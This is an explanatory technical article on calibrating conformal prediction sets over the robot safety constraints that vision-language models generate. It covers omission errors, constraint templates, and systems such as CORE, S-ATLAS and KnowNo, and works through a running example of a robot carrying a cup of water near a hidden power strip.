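# Coverage guarantees when a vision-language model proposes its own robot constraints

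## Robot constraints, candidate lists and conformal prediction

A safety filter is a program that runs between a robot's controller and its motors. It changes each command only as much as needed for the resulting motion to satisfy a list of constraints, which are rules on motion or behaviour such as "do not hit the table" or "do not carry liquid over the laptop". Engineers usually write this list in advance. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, can now write one from a camera image of a room that no engineer has seen.

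A list of constraints proposed by a vision-language model (VLM) will probably include some that are needless, and it may lack one that the robot needs. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses labelled past cases to set a threshold on the model's confidence. The candidates that pass the threshold form a set that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This helps with only part of the problem, because the method can't add a correct constraint that the VLM never proposed.

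As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that calibrates conformal sets over constraints a VLM generated for a safety filter. Existing experiments cover robot planning, action selection and question answering. The mathematics applies unchanged to constraints, since it does not depend on what the candidates describe, but the measured results are at best a rough indication of what to expect for constraints.

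### From a sentence to a limit on motion

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built what is probably the closest real system in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*. They point out that existing safety filters assume somebody has already defined the constraints in terms of the robot's state, which in practice limits them to geometric constraints, such as not colliding with a shelf or with the robot itself. Their filter adds common-sense constraints. The robot arm holds an object, a camera system maps and labels the things around it, and a language model (GPT-4o) receives the labels and a short description of the scene, supplied by a user or a VLM. For a cup of water near a laptop, the model outputs that "above" is an unsafe position relative to the laptop, that the robot should move with caution near the laptop, and that it should not rotate the cup freely.

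Each entry then has to become something a controller can compute with. For "above", the software fits a smooth, rounded box around the laptop's measured points and stretches it upward past the robot's reach. A function h is positive outside that region, zero on its boundary and negative inside. At every time step the filter looks for the joint velocities closest to the commanded ones, subject to the condition

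dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary the condition allows a fast approach. Closer in, the permitted speed of approach shrinks, and at the boundary itself it is zero, so a hand that starts outside the forbidden region stays outside. Engineers call such an h a control barrier function. The "caution" entry makes α smaller (in one demonstration, a quarter of h² in place of h²), and the rotation entry adds a penalty for tilting the cup, which is softer than a hard limit.

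Later papers present other filters of this family. *VLSA* (2025) describes a barrier function derived from a language instruction and a camera view. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) pairs a VLM with a filter for mobile robots. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes its constraint as a sentence.

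The guarantee holds only where an h has been defined. In one comparison by Brunke and colleagues, people steered the arm by remote control while it held a cup of water in a scene with a laptop and books. Without a filter, the motion violated at least one constraint in 59% of time steps. A filter with only the geometric constraints reduced this to 42%, and one with the full list reduced it to zero. The geometric filter enforced every constraint on its list, but none of them concerned water. The zero covers only the constraints that the language model generated, so it would not reflect a hazard missing from the model's list.

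On a separate benchmark of just over 50 constraints that people had written down as correct, Brunke and colleagues recovered 78% when they asked GPT-4o for the whole list in one prompt and 99% when they asked about one object and one relation at a time. The 99% is impressive, but the team adjusted its final prompt until the accuracy on its validation data was high enough, and new kinds of scene may well be harder. Many of the proposed constraints were also superfluous. Only 29% of those from the single prompt were among the correct ones, and 60% of those from the separate prompts. Enforcing all of them would be a problem, because every superfluous constraint closes off part of the workspace or slows the robot down, and enough of them would prevent it from moving the cup across the desk. A rule that shortens the list would therefore be useful, provided that somebody can say how often it removes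 a correct constraint.

### A cup, a desk and a power strip

The running example is an invented scene in which a robot carries an open cup of water across a desk. The desk holds a laptop, a lamp and a power strip half hidden under papers, and a person sits at one end. The VLM proposes four constraints from the camera image: keep clear of the laptop, keep the cup upright, slow down near the person, and keep clear of the lamp. These four form the candidate list, which includes nothing about the power strip.

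A filter that enforced all four would still let the cup pass directly over the strip, upright and at a moderate speed. Suppose that an expert who inspects the desk afterwards names "keep clear of the power strip" as the correct constraint for this scene. (Real desks need several constraints at once, which complicates the meaning of "correct"; one labelled constraint per scene keeps the arithmetic readable.)

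### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The usual version is split conformal prediction, so called because it keeps the cases that set the threshold separate from the model's training data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents it in full generality.

It begins with a calibration set: N past scenes, each with the VLM's candidate list and an expert's note of which candidate was correct. For each scene one computes a nonconformity score, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer little support. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct candidate. One then sorts the N scores and takes as the threshold the score at rank

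⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where ε is the error rate one is willing to tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scene every candidate gets a score by the same formula, and those at or below the threshold make up the prediction set.

Take N = 19 and ε = 0.1. The rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, or the second largest. Suppose for now that the correct constraint was on the list in all 19 past scenes, and that the sorted scores end in 0.63, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.93. The threshold is then 0.78, and a candidate survives if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.22. On the desk with the cup, with made-up probabilities, this happens:

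| Constraint | Model's probability | Score | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of the laptop | 0.46 | 0.54 | yes |
| Keep the cup upright | 0.31 | 0.69 | yes |
| Slow down near the person | 0.15 | 0.85 | no |
| Keep clear of the lamp | 0.08 | 0.92 | no |
| Keep clear of the power strip | never proposed | none | cannot be |

The 90% comes from ranking the score of the new scene's correct answer together with the 19 calibration scores. If the new scene is statistically indistinguishable from the calibration scenes and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 18 or less, which has probability 18/20. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the general result that any one of n such values is at most the k-th smallest with probability at least k/n. The guarantee holds even if the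 VLM is poor, but a poor model produces high scores on the calibration scenes, which raise the threshold and make the sets larger.

The +1 in the formula accounts for the new scene. Because of it, a finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration scenes for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. With only 8 scenes, the rank for 90% coverage would be ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the convention is to set the threshold to infinity and keep everything.

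Coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct answer, and the guarantee applies to its average over new scenes and over random choices of calibration scenes. Average coverage of 90% is compatible with 98% on tidy desks and 58% on cluttered ones, if one desk in five is cluttered. With only 19 calibration scenes, drawn independently, the coverage of a particular threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. A robot calibrated once, on an unlucky batch of scenes, can stay below target for as long as it uses that threshold.

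The condition that nothing distinguishes the new scene from the calibration scenes is called exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines it as the property that reordering the data points, including the new one, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single source and random samples taken without replacement from a fixed pool are both exchangeable. Calibration scenes from a laboratory are generally not exchangeable with a new scene from somebody's kitchen.

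### The list belongs to the input

In textbook conformal prediction, the possible answers are fixed beforehand. A classifier for handwritten digits, for example, has the same ten labels for every image. Here the VLM writes new options for each scene, so each calibration input is an image together with its list of options. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) makes this explicit for robot plans by appending the generated options to the model's prompt and treating the combined text as the input.

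The coverage guarantee can still hold when a model writes the candidate lists, as long as the same model writes every list with the same prompt and sampling settings. If the scenes are exchangeable, and each list depends only on its own scene and on fresh randomness, then the pairs of scene and list are exchangeable too. Changing the generator breaks this link between the calibration lists and the new ones. For example, an engineer who hears about the power strip may add "also consider electrical hazards" to the prompt. The change is sensible, but the threshold was calibrated on lists from the old prompt, so its guarantee doesn't carry over to lists from the new one.

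Two experiments with language models answering multiple-choice questions with fixed options suggest how large the effect can be. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the trained model and the questions the same and varied only the numerical precision and the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the model's probability concentrates on the most likely answer. Their target was 90% coverage on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, with one deployed configuration (4-bit precision, temperature 0.5). Over eight small models, thresholds from that same configuration gave 90.2% coverage on average, while thresholds from the eleven other configurations gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. Low temperatures caused most of the shortfall, which makes sense because they push probability toward the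 top option, so a correct answer in second place scores much worse than the threshold allowed for. Elsewhere in their tests, a similar mismatch did little harm or even led to coverage above the target, so a standard margin cannot correct for it.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested changes of prompt in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Their procedure is related to the one above. The model either answers or abstains, and the threshold is set to keep the error rate among its answers below 10%. They calibrated a small model on one prompt template, then switched to a template that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and the error rate rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating on the new template reduced it to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions, down from 67%. A third template, which only made the wording more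 formal, had little effect (7.8% errors). Nobody could have told from the prompts alone which change was harmless, so the cautious policy is to recalibrate after every change. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives the same remedy for AI agents, which is to calibrate on fresh data from the updated system.

When the candidate list is generated, changing the model or prompt also changes what is on the list. Neither experiment could measure this effect because both kept the options fixed. Doula and Mühlhäuser deliberately left out open-ended generation to keep the comparison clean. When the configuration that will run is unknown, they propose calibrating on each candidate configuration separately and using the largest threshold, and they prove that this keeps coverage at the target under every configuration included.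 For constraints, this would help with half of the problem, because a larger threshold lets more of the listed candidates through but cannot add one that is missing, such as the power strip.

Recalibrating a constraint generator for a new VLM also takes more work than re-running a script. The stored images and the expert's knowledge of what was dangerous in each can be reused, but the new VLM has to write a new list for every scene, and a person or a program has to decide again which entry, if any, is correct.

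### Two ways to miss

The "if any" deserves its own term. An omission is the event that no entry on the candidate list matches the correct answer. A selection error is the event that the correct answer was on the list and the threshold removed it. Since a prediction set contains only candidates, an omission always ends in a miss, and the law of total probability gives

P(miss) = P(omission) + P(selection error | no omission) × P(no omission).

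*MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to analyse question answering, where a model samples several free-text answers, all of which may be wrong. The identity holds unchanged for constraints.

Suppose the VLM omits the correct constraint in 8% of scenes and the threshold keeps it in 90% of the others. A team would have to estimate the omission rate from labelled scenes. Out of 1,000 scenes, the VLM omits the correct constraint in 80. The threshold discards it in 92 of the remaining 920 and keeps it in 828. Overall coverage is 82.8%, though the system's designer may believe it is 90%.

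That belief is easy to form when assembling a calibration set. Some scenes will have no correct candidate, and the obvious choice is to drop them because there is nothing correct to score. The worked example above did this implicitly by assuming that all 19 lists were complete. Hu and colleagues criticise earlier question-answering methods for dropping such scenes or simply assuming that omissions do not occur. The resulting threshold is valid for scenes without an omission, but a robot looking at a new desk cannot tell whether the correct candidate is missing from its list.

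Choosing a smaller ε can reduce selection errors as far as one likes, but it makes the sets larger and restricts the robot more. It does not reduce omissions. Even a filter that enforces the entire list covers only 92% of scenes, so coverage cannot exceed one minus the omission rate. To reach 90% overall, the threshold must cover 0.90/0.92, or about 97.8%, of the scenes where the correct constraint is on the list, and no threshold can reach 95% overall.

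Omissions can be kept in the calibration set by giving each one an infinite score, as Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*. This accounts for the omissions but does not remove the ceiling on coverage. With 19 scenes and the threshold at the 18th score, one omission is tolerable because it occupies rank 19, but a second makes the threshold infinite. At an omission rate of 8%, this would happen to about 46% of calibration sets of that size. Using more scenes makes it rarer only if the omission rate is below ε. When the threshold is infinite, the prediction set contains every possible answer, including those nobody has written down, and a safety filter cannot enforce such a set. Shahrokhi and colleagues therefore describe a minimum achievable error rate for any generator that draws a finite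 sample. In one of their tests, GPT-4o-mini found a correct solution to competition mathematics problems within 25 attempts about 85% of the time, so the minimum error rate for that model with 25 attempts is near 15%.

A residual option is an extra entry on the candidate list, such as "none of the above", that stands for everything not on the list. In a scene with an omission, the residual option becomes the correct label and gets a finite score like any other entry, which removes the 92% ceiling. Ren and colleagues add one to every list of robot plans, worded "an option not listed here". However, the residual option doesn't give a safety filter a constraint, because "none of the above" doesn't correspond to a region of space from which to build a barrier function. At the desk, a prediction set that includes the residual option could make the robot stop or ask the person, which would be a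 good outcome, but whoever answers would still have to decide what the robot should avoid.

All of these rates depend on the matching rule, which is the test that decides whether a generated candidate counts as the correct answer. With free text, this test seldom requires identical wording. For one model with five sampled answers to each trivia question, Hu and colleagues measured an omission rate of 1.1% with a loose threshold on sentence similarity and 13.5% with a stricter one. With robot constraints, a candidate can also count as a match even if the robot can't act on it. Had the VLM proposed "keep liquids away from electrical equipment", a lenient rule would have counted the power strip as covered, but the filter could have acted on that sentence only if the perception software had also found the strip under the papers.

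## Constraint templates and predicates in language-guided safety filters

Language-guided filters accept only a few forms of constraint, each with its own conversion code, because software has to turn every sentence into a region or a limit. A correct constraint can be missing because nobody proposed it, or because it fits none of the forms and so the system cannot state it.

### Templates with a free slot for the object

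Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a filter for wheeled robots that takes its constraints from a user's instructions. GPT-4o translates each instruction into a template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object it concerns, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. The templates cover three kinds of instruction:

- Spatial exclusion keeps the robot from entering, approaching or passing beneath something ("avoid the swimming pool").
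- Kinematic modulation limits the robot's speed, either everywhere or near an object ("reduce speed near the sofa").
- Abstract intent is vague guidance ("be extra careful near stairs"), which the language model has to resolve into a region, a speed limit or both.

Each completed template defines a margin that stays positive while the robot complies. For an exclusion, the margin is the distance to the object minus the buffer. For a speed limit, it is the limit minus the current speed. An intent constraint uses the larger of these two margins, so a robot close to the stairs still complies if it drives slowly. At every step, the filter samples command sequences, simulates them, and overrides the planned command when the smallest predicted margin is too low. Feng and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee for this filter, since it relies on sampling and simulates only a short way ahead.

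Tests of the language-guided filter covered 12 simulated indoor and outdoor environments with perfect sensing, and 22 constraints or combinations of constraints, with five runs each. The robot respected the constraint in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the kind of constraint, compared with 0% to 80% for a filter that only avoided collisions. Respecting the constraint while also reaching the goal was harder. With the two intent constraints, the robot committed no violations in ten runs but ran out of time in four, because the excluded region had grown too large or the filter kept overriding the planner. A real robot in a cluttered office also obeyed "Don't go under the standing desk", but with the collision-only filter it took the shortcut under the desk.

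*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the baselines, uses a single form of constraint, "keep out of this region". A user names the region, and an object detector draws a box around it. Feng and colleagues could test this system on exclusions and on "do not pass beneath" rules, which it happened to satisfy because it projects the box onto the floor. They could not test it on buffers, speed limits or vague instructions because it had no way to represent them.

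The five-field template cannot express every constraint. "Keep the cup upright" does not fit it, because no field describes tilt. Feng and colleagues point out that designers can add fields for new classes of constraint, but somebody also has to write the margin function behind each new field. Until then, the language model can only ask the user for clarification or fill in the nearest template, and a near fit can be mistaken for a correct one. In their example "be quiet around the bed", the model has to express quietness as distance and speed because no field measures noise. That is probably reasonable for a bed and a slow robot, but using a speed limit in place of a tilt limit would let the robot slowly pour out a cup of water.

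In a separate test of the translation step, GPT-4o produced the correct template in 52 of 60 attempts and requested clarification from the user in the other eight. It never returned a wrong template, which is encouraging, but all 12 instructions had a correct template, so the test does not show how GPT-4o handles an instruction that no template fits.

*VLSA* describes the most restrictive arrangement of this kind. A VLM names the most critical obstacle for a robot arm, preferably from a predefined list, and the only rule is not to touch it. Over 1,600 simulated episodes, the share without any collision rose from 17% to 69% when the arm could both move and rotate its hand. The paper's theorem rules out a collision between the hand and the named obstacle, assuming the VLM named the right one. A second obstacle on the same table gets no barrier, and misidentified obstacles caused some of the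 remaining collisions.

### An enumerated list of decisions

The object field in the five-field template accepts any text, so the possible constraints cannot all be listed. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, used a finite list, but of actions rather than constraints. Their planner, S-ATLAS, directs teams of household robots in simulated homes. Five actions (go to, grab, put down, open a door, remain idle), combined with the known objects and places, give 28 possible decisions. At each step a language model scores all 28 for one robot, and a conformal threshold selects the prediction set. If the set contains a single decision, it goes into the plan. If it contains several, the robots can choose again in a different order, and if this does not help, a person decides.

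Because a plan has many steps, Wang and colleagues calibrate on whole missions. Each calibration mission's score is one minus the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct decision in that mission, so the guarantee covers the entire plan. The guarantee assumes that the robots execute every action without error and that the person who helps chooses correctly.

On 110 missions with 1 to 15 robots and GPT-3.5 as the language model, the plans were correct 94.6% of the time for a target of 90%, and 96.6% for a target of 95%. The system requested help with 4.4% of decisions at the 90% target and 8.1% at the 95% target. With a weaker model, Llama 2 7B, the help rates rose to 25% and 40%.

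The correct decision is always on this list, provided that the list can express it. In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 instead wrote four options for the team's next move. At least one of the four was valid in 95% of steps with one robot, 85% with two, 48% with three and 20% with ten. Allowing up to ten options barely helped with three robots, where the share stayed between 48% and 52%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to generation, because the model had to write a joint move for the whole team, whereas S-ATLAS queries the model about one robot at a time. With one robot, however, the two tasks are the same, and 5% of steps still lacked a valid option.

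Enumeration is practical only when the list is short. A list of joint moves for 15 robots would have 28¹⁵ entries, about 5 × 10²¹, so the robots in S-ATLAS choose their moves one at a time. Wang and colleagues also assume that the planner starts with a complete map of objects and their locations. If an object were missing from the map, the list would not include decisions about it.

A designer could enumerate constraints in the same way, by combining every form of constraint with every object that a detector finds. Brunke and colleagues came close to this by prompting about one object and one relation at a time. On the desk with the cup, two forms ("keep clear of" and "slow down near") and four detected objects (laptop, lamp, papers, person) give eight candidates, and "keep the cup upright" makes nine. "Keep clear of the power strip" is added only if the detector finds the strip under the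 papers. The VLM no longer has to identify the hazard, so the omission rate depends on the detector and the choice of forms.

### A filter that takes the sentence itself

A safety filter can avoid templates if it is trained to take the constraint sentence as an input. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, a VLM encodes camera images and a constraint together as a list of numbers, which the filter receives. The VLM can encode any sentence, so in principle the filter can accept any constraint, but the constraints used in training followed two patterns, "avoid the [object]" and "grasp the [colour] cube".

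The researchers tested how well the filter carries over to new instances of these patterns. In a grasping task, they let the robot head for the object it was supposed to avoid. It collided in 26% of runs when the object was familiar from training and in 52% when it was not. In a wiping task, the rate rose from 38% to 56%. In a third task, the robot had to stack blocks in a prescribed order of colours. With three blocks, two of them in unfamiliar colours, it picked the correct blocks in 82% of runs, about as often as with familiar colours. With four blocks, the rate fell from 64% with familiar colours to 44% with unfamiliar ones.

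This is partial transfer within two known families of constraints, and the researchers say that the filter guarantees nothing and is still limited to those types. One of their tests also shows a problem that templates do not have. When they asked for a "cube" of a certain colour and the only object of that colour was a cylinder, the robot still went for the right object in 64% of runs. The user may well have wanted this, but a learned filter of this kind computes an action for every sentence, even one that matches nothing in the scene or its training, and gives no warning that the constraint lies outside what it has learned.

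A VLM also does not remove the need for hand-written definitions of failure. The researchers tried eleven VLMs as judges, but the most accurate one overall recognised only 56% of the failures. To train the filter, they still had to define failure by measured distances between objects.

### CORE: four operators and any object

In the systems described so far, a user or programmer supplied the constraint, or the VLM supplied only the name of an obstacle. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) left the whole task to the VLM. Their system, CORE, is for mobile robots in places without a prewritten map or list of rules. Every few seconds, a VLM receives the current camera image and writes constraints for that scene.

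Each constraint is a predicate, which consists of an operator and a class of object, as in AROUND(wet_floor_sign). There are four operators:

- ON(class) selects the image pixels of a surface, such as a floor or a sidewalk.
- NEAR(class) selects the pixels of a solid object. The code is identical to that for ON, and the two names differ only in what the prompt tells the VLM to use them for.
- AROUND(class) selects the object and a margin around it. It is for hazards and for people who need some distance.
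- BETWEEN(class) selects the area spanned by several objects of one class, such as a row of traffic cones. Technically this is the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all of them.

The class can be any word. The prompt describes five categories to look for: physical obstacles, signs of danger nearby, people and other things the robot should keep its distance from, barriers made of several objects, and surfaces meant for travel. It mentions nothing specific to the test environments. The VLM first writes a short justification, then the classes it considers relevant, then a list of unsafe predicates and a list of safe ones.

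Both CORE and the five-field template are for robots that drive on a floor. Applied to the desk anyway, they can express most of the constraints from the running example:

| Constraint | Five-field template | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of the laptop | exclusion with a buffer | AROUND(laptop), unsafe |
| Keep the cup upright | no field for tilt | no operator |
| Slow down near the person | speed limit | only as a forbidden zone, AROUND(person) |
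| Keep clear of the lamp | exclusion with a buffer | NEAR(lamp), unsafe |
| Keep clear of the power strip | exclusion with a buffer | AROUND(power_strip), unsafe |

The constraint that the VLM omitted in the example is expressible in both, so a richer set of forms would not have produced it.

To turn predicates into a barrier function, CORE first passes the class names to a segmentation model, which marks the matching pixels, and the operators then produce regions in the image. A depth camera gives each pixel's position in space, and the software collects the resulting points in a floor map with cells 20 cm wide. It treats a cell as safe if at least half of the points in it are labelled safe. The barrier function h(x) is the distance from the robot's position x to the edge of the safe area, positive inside and negative outside. From there on, the filter works like the one by Brunke and colleagues.

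A correct predicate can still produce a poor region. CORE creates the margin for AROUND by widening the object's outline in the image with a 50-pixel kernel, which normally adds 25 pixels on each side. With the simulated camera, 25 pixels correspond to roughly 0.6 m sideways at 7 m, the farthest distance CORE uses, but less than 0.3 m at 3 m, the nearest. The size of the buffer for AROUND(forklift) therefore depends on how far the robot was from the forklift when it took the picture.

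### What happens to ground that nobody declared safe

CORE computes the permitted part of the image as

safe region = (union of all areas declared safe) \ (union of all areas declared unsafe),

where the backslash means "without". A pixel counts as safe only if the VLM has included it in some safe area and in no unsafe one. Ground that the VLM never mentions is therefore closed to the robot. In the filter by Brunke and colleagues the default is the opposite: the arm may go anywhere except into the regions built from listed constraints, so every omitted hazard leaves its surroundings open.

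When areas are unsafe by default, the robot cannot cross a lawn that the VLM omits, which is a nuisance. If the VLM also misses a hole in that lawn, the second mistake does no harm because the robot will not go there. An omitted hazard is dangerous mainly when it lies inside an area that the VLM has labeled safe.

In one of the simulated hospital runs, the VLM missed a wet floor sign that was visible in the image. It declared the floor safe, marked a trash can and a table as obstacles, and wrote in its justification that there were "no hazards or social entities". The sign's pixels would still be outside the safe region, provided that the segmentation model did not mistake them for floor. But the wet floor around the sign was open to the robot, because only AROUND(wet_floor_sign) would have excluded it.

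On the desk, a rule of this kind would keep the cup away from the power strip even if the VLM declared the desk surface safe and never mentioned the strip. The strip and the papers on top of it would both be closed to the cup because neither is desk surface. However, the rule would leave no margin for splashes, and if the segmentation mask for the desk surface included the papers, the whole area would be open. The robot also could not carry the cup over a harmless notebook until the VLM declared notebooks safe.

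An omission can also affect the floor map after later images arrive, because the map pools points from successive images. If the VLM misses the hazard in one image and reports it in the next, and both images contribute the same number of points to a cell, exactly half of the points are labeled safe and the cell stays open. Later images are usually taken from closer up and contribute more points, which helps, but a late detection still has to outweigh the earlier mistakes before the filter reacts to it.

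### Experiments with CORE

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor residential area. In six tasks, the planner steered the robot toward something that a collision detector would not object to: through a line of cones, close to a working forklift, into the area around a wet floor sign, close to a person, over a curb, and across a lawn. Six other tasks were harmless, and a good filter should leave them alone. Each task had five runs from random starting positions. Converted from percentages to runs, the results were:

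| Filter | Harmless runs completed (of 30) | Unsafe runs prevented (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| CORE with the correct constraints supplied | 30 | 29 |
| CORE | 29 | 28 |
| Constraints written in advance, without images | 28 | 5 |
| Collision avoidance only | 30 | 0 |

For the third row, a language model received CORE's prompt before the robot set off and had to write its rules without seeing the scene. It produced generic rules, such as avoiding hazard indicators, which worked only where the signs of danger were obvious. The difference between 5 and 28 is strong evidence that constraints should come from the scene itself. CORE failed twice because the VLM identified the constraint only in later images, when the robot had already gone too far.

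In laboratory tests on a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 harmless runs and 13 of 15 unsafe ones. One of the four failures occurred because the VLM proposed a constraint that was too strict. The other three occurred because the perception software misplaced or misidentified objects.

A further test used 100 single images from the experiments. Gemma 3 27B, the open model that CORE uses, gave correct safe predicates 91% of the time and correct unsafe ones 85% of the time, in about four seconds per image. The smaller Gemma 3 12B took half as long and reached 83% and 67%. Qwen3-VL 30B took almost 27 seconds and reached 77% and 73%. LLaVA 13B never produced output in the required format. Under CORE's default, this failure would be harmless because the robot would have no area it was allowed to enter.

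The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. Removing the rules for choosing among the operators lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on unsafe predicates from 85% to 80% and hardly changed its accuracy on safe ones. Removing the written justification lowered accuracy to 77% on unsafe predicates and from 91% to 61% on safe ones. Losing the justification would mostly affect which ground the robot can use, so a designer who checked only for missed hazards would underestimate the effect.

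### The guarantee and the share γ

CORE gives a non-conformal guarantee that the robot will stay out of unsafe regions for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ, for example 90%. The guarantee does not use the VLM's confidence, which Ravichandran and colleagues name as a limitation. Their perception model uses an average error rate and does not measure how uncertain the VLM is about a particular image. A conformal threshold on predicates would need such a measure.

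The barrier function protects the robot only from regions that are already on the map. The filter's guarantee therefore requires the robot to detect every hazard before entering it, so that no map update marks the robot's current position as unsafe. Perception can fail, so the team bounds how often this requirement is not met. The bound relies mainly on a detection probability function m(r), the probability that one new image leads to the correct detection of an unsafe region at distance r.

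Let r now be the distance to the nearest unsafe region that the robot has not yet detected, and let

D = c/(r + ℓ),

where c and ℓ are positive constants. D is small while the undetected hazard is far away, and it reaches its largest value, c/ℓ, when the robot enters the hazard. Each additional image makes it less likely that something nearby is still undetected, so the expected value of D falls. Driving forward raises it again. The robot has to take enough images for its speed to keep the expected value at or below (δ − γ)c/ℓ, where γ is a share of the risk explained below.

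The last step uses Ville's inequality, which applies to a quantity that is never negative and whose expected next value never exceeds its current one. For any a between 0 and 1, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/a times its starting value is at most a. Here a = δ − γ and the starting value is (δ − γ)c/ℓ, so 1/a times the starting value is c/ℓ, the value at which the robot enters the hazard. The probability that the robot ever enters the hazard is therefore at most δ − γ, however long the run.

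All of this depends on m(r) being right, but the VLM's errors can repeat. If it does not recognise a hazard in one image, it may fail on the next ten for the same reason. Ravichandran and colleagues handle this by setting aside a share γ of the total risk δ for contexts in which the VLM cannot detect the hazard at all. In the remaining contexts, which are allotted a risk of δ − γ, m(r) has to hold, with some caution built in for errors that persist over a few images.

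In effect, γ is a rate of persistent omissions, and δ can never be smaller than γ, however many images the robot takes.

Estimates of γ are hard to find. The main text assigns it one third of the allowed risk by choice, without measuring it, and the worked example in the appendix sets it to zero. In that example, the team starts from the 85% accuracy on unsafe predicates, takes 75% as a cautious lower bound, and assumes that this bound holds in every context, an assumption they call "not conservative". At a top speed of 0.35 m/s and about three seconds per image, the robot observes a hazard three times over 4 m, and the team obtains the certificate for δ = 0.1 on this basis.

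The chance that all three looks miss a hazard depends heavily on whether the misses are independent. If each look misses the hazard with probability 25% and the misses are independent, all three fail in 0.25³, or about 1.6%, of cases. If instead the VLM always fails in a quarter of contexts and never in the others, all three fail in 25% of cases, even though its accuracy on single images is the same. The team acknowledges the second possibility, which would lower the guarantee from 90% to 75%.

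The experiments suggest that the VLM's errors were closer to independent across images, at least in these scenes. The VLM got 15% of unsafe predicates wrong on single images, but only two of 30 unsafe runs failed, and it recognised the wet floor sign in four runs out of five. However, cones, forklifts and warning signs are supposed to be conspicuous. A power strip half hidden under papers looks much the same from every angle the robot is likely to see it from, so a VLM that misses it once will probably keep missing it.

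The same experiments are too small to certify γ. Estimating it directly would require many separate contexts, several images of each hazard, and a count of the hazards that the VLM missed in every image. To show with 95% confidence that γ is at most 3.3%, one third of δ = 0.1, a team would need about 90 independent contexts with no persistent misses. Six unsafe tasks with no persistent misses would only show that γ is below about 39%. Ravichandran and colleagues cite the fact that CORE prevented 93% of unsafe runs as support for the 90% guarantee. But 28 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, even ignoring that the runs come from only six tasks.

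Conformal calibration would not need a separate estimate of γ. If a team calibrated on whole runs, as Wang and colleagues do with missions, a run in which the VLM never recognised a hazard would enter the calibration set with an infinite score, and the team would not have to decide whether errors in successive images are independent. The team would still have to collect and label the runs, and the result would hold only for new runs exchangeable with them.

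## KnowNo: four generated options and "an option not listed here"

Giving every omission an infinite score counts the failures correctly, but it doesn't give the robot a way to react to an incomplete list. KnowNo, a framework Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, provides one by treating the choice of the robot's next step as a multiple-choice question with four generated answers and a fifth that reads "an option not listed here". If the right step is missing from the four, the fifth answer is correct, and the robot can ask a person what to do.

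The measurements date from 2023, mostly with PaLM-2L, a Google language model that newer models have since surpassed. A current model would probably need less help on the same tasks, but no model can infer which side of a bowl a person means from an instruction that only says "next to".

### From a sentence to a letter

A language model produces a plan token by token, and the probability of the whole sentence is the product of the token probabilities. Every additional token multiplies the product by a number below one, so long plans tend to score worse than short ones, whatever their merit. The same plan can also appear in several wordings that split its probability among them. KnowNo avoids both problems by asking for a single letter:

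1. A first prompt contains the objects in the scene, the user's instruction and a few worked examples. The language model writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning.
2. The software adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles the five, so the residual option can end up under any letter from A to E.
3. A second prompt shows the shuffled list and asks which option is correct. The probability of each letter is the model's confidence in that option.
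4. A conformal threshold removes the options with too little confidence.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it turns the remaining options into a question for a person.

In one illustration, a user tells the robot to place "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The model assigns 0.44 to microwaving the plastic bowl, 0.41 to microwaving the metal bowl, 0.08 and 0.03 to two ways of throwing a bowl away, and 0.04 to "an option not listed here." Only the two microwave plans meet the minimum confidence of 0.21, so the robot asks which bowl the user means.

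Using letters made a large difference in a simulated task with vague numbers ("a few blocks"), where the generated options varied most in length. At a target of 85% success, the average set based on letter probabilities had 2.17 of the five options, and the robot asked a question in 79% of trials. With whole-sentence probabilities, the average set had 4.06 options, and the robot asked every time. Correcting the sentence scores for length did not help, so Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidence more accurate.

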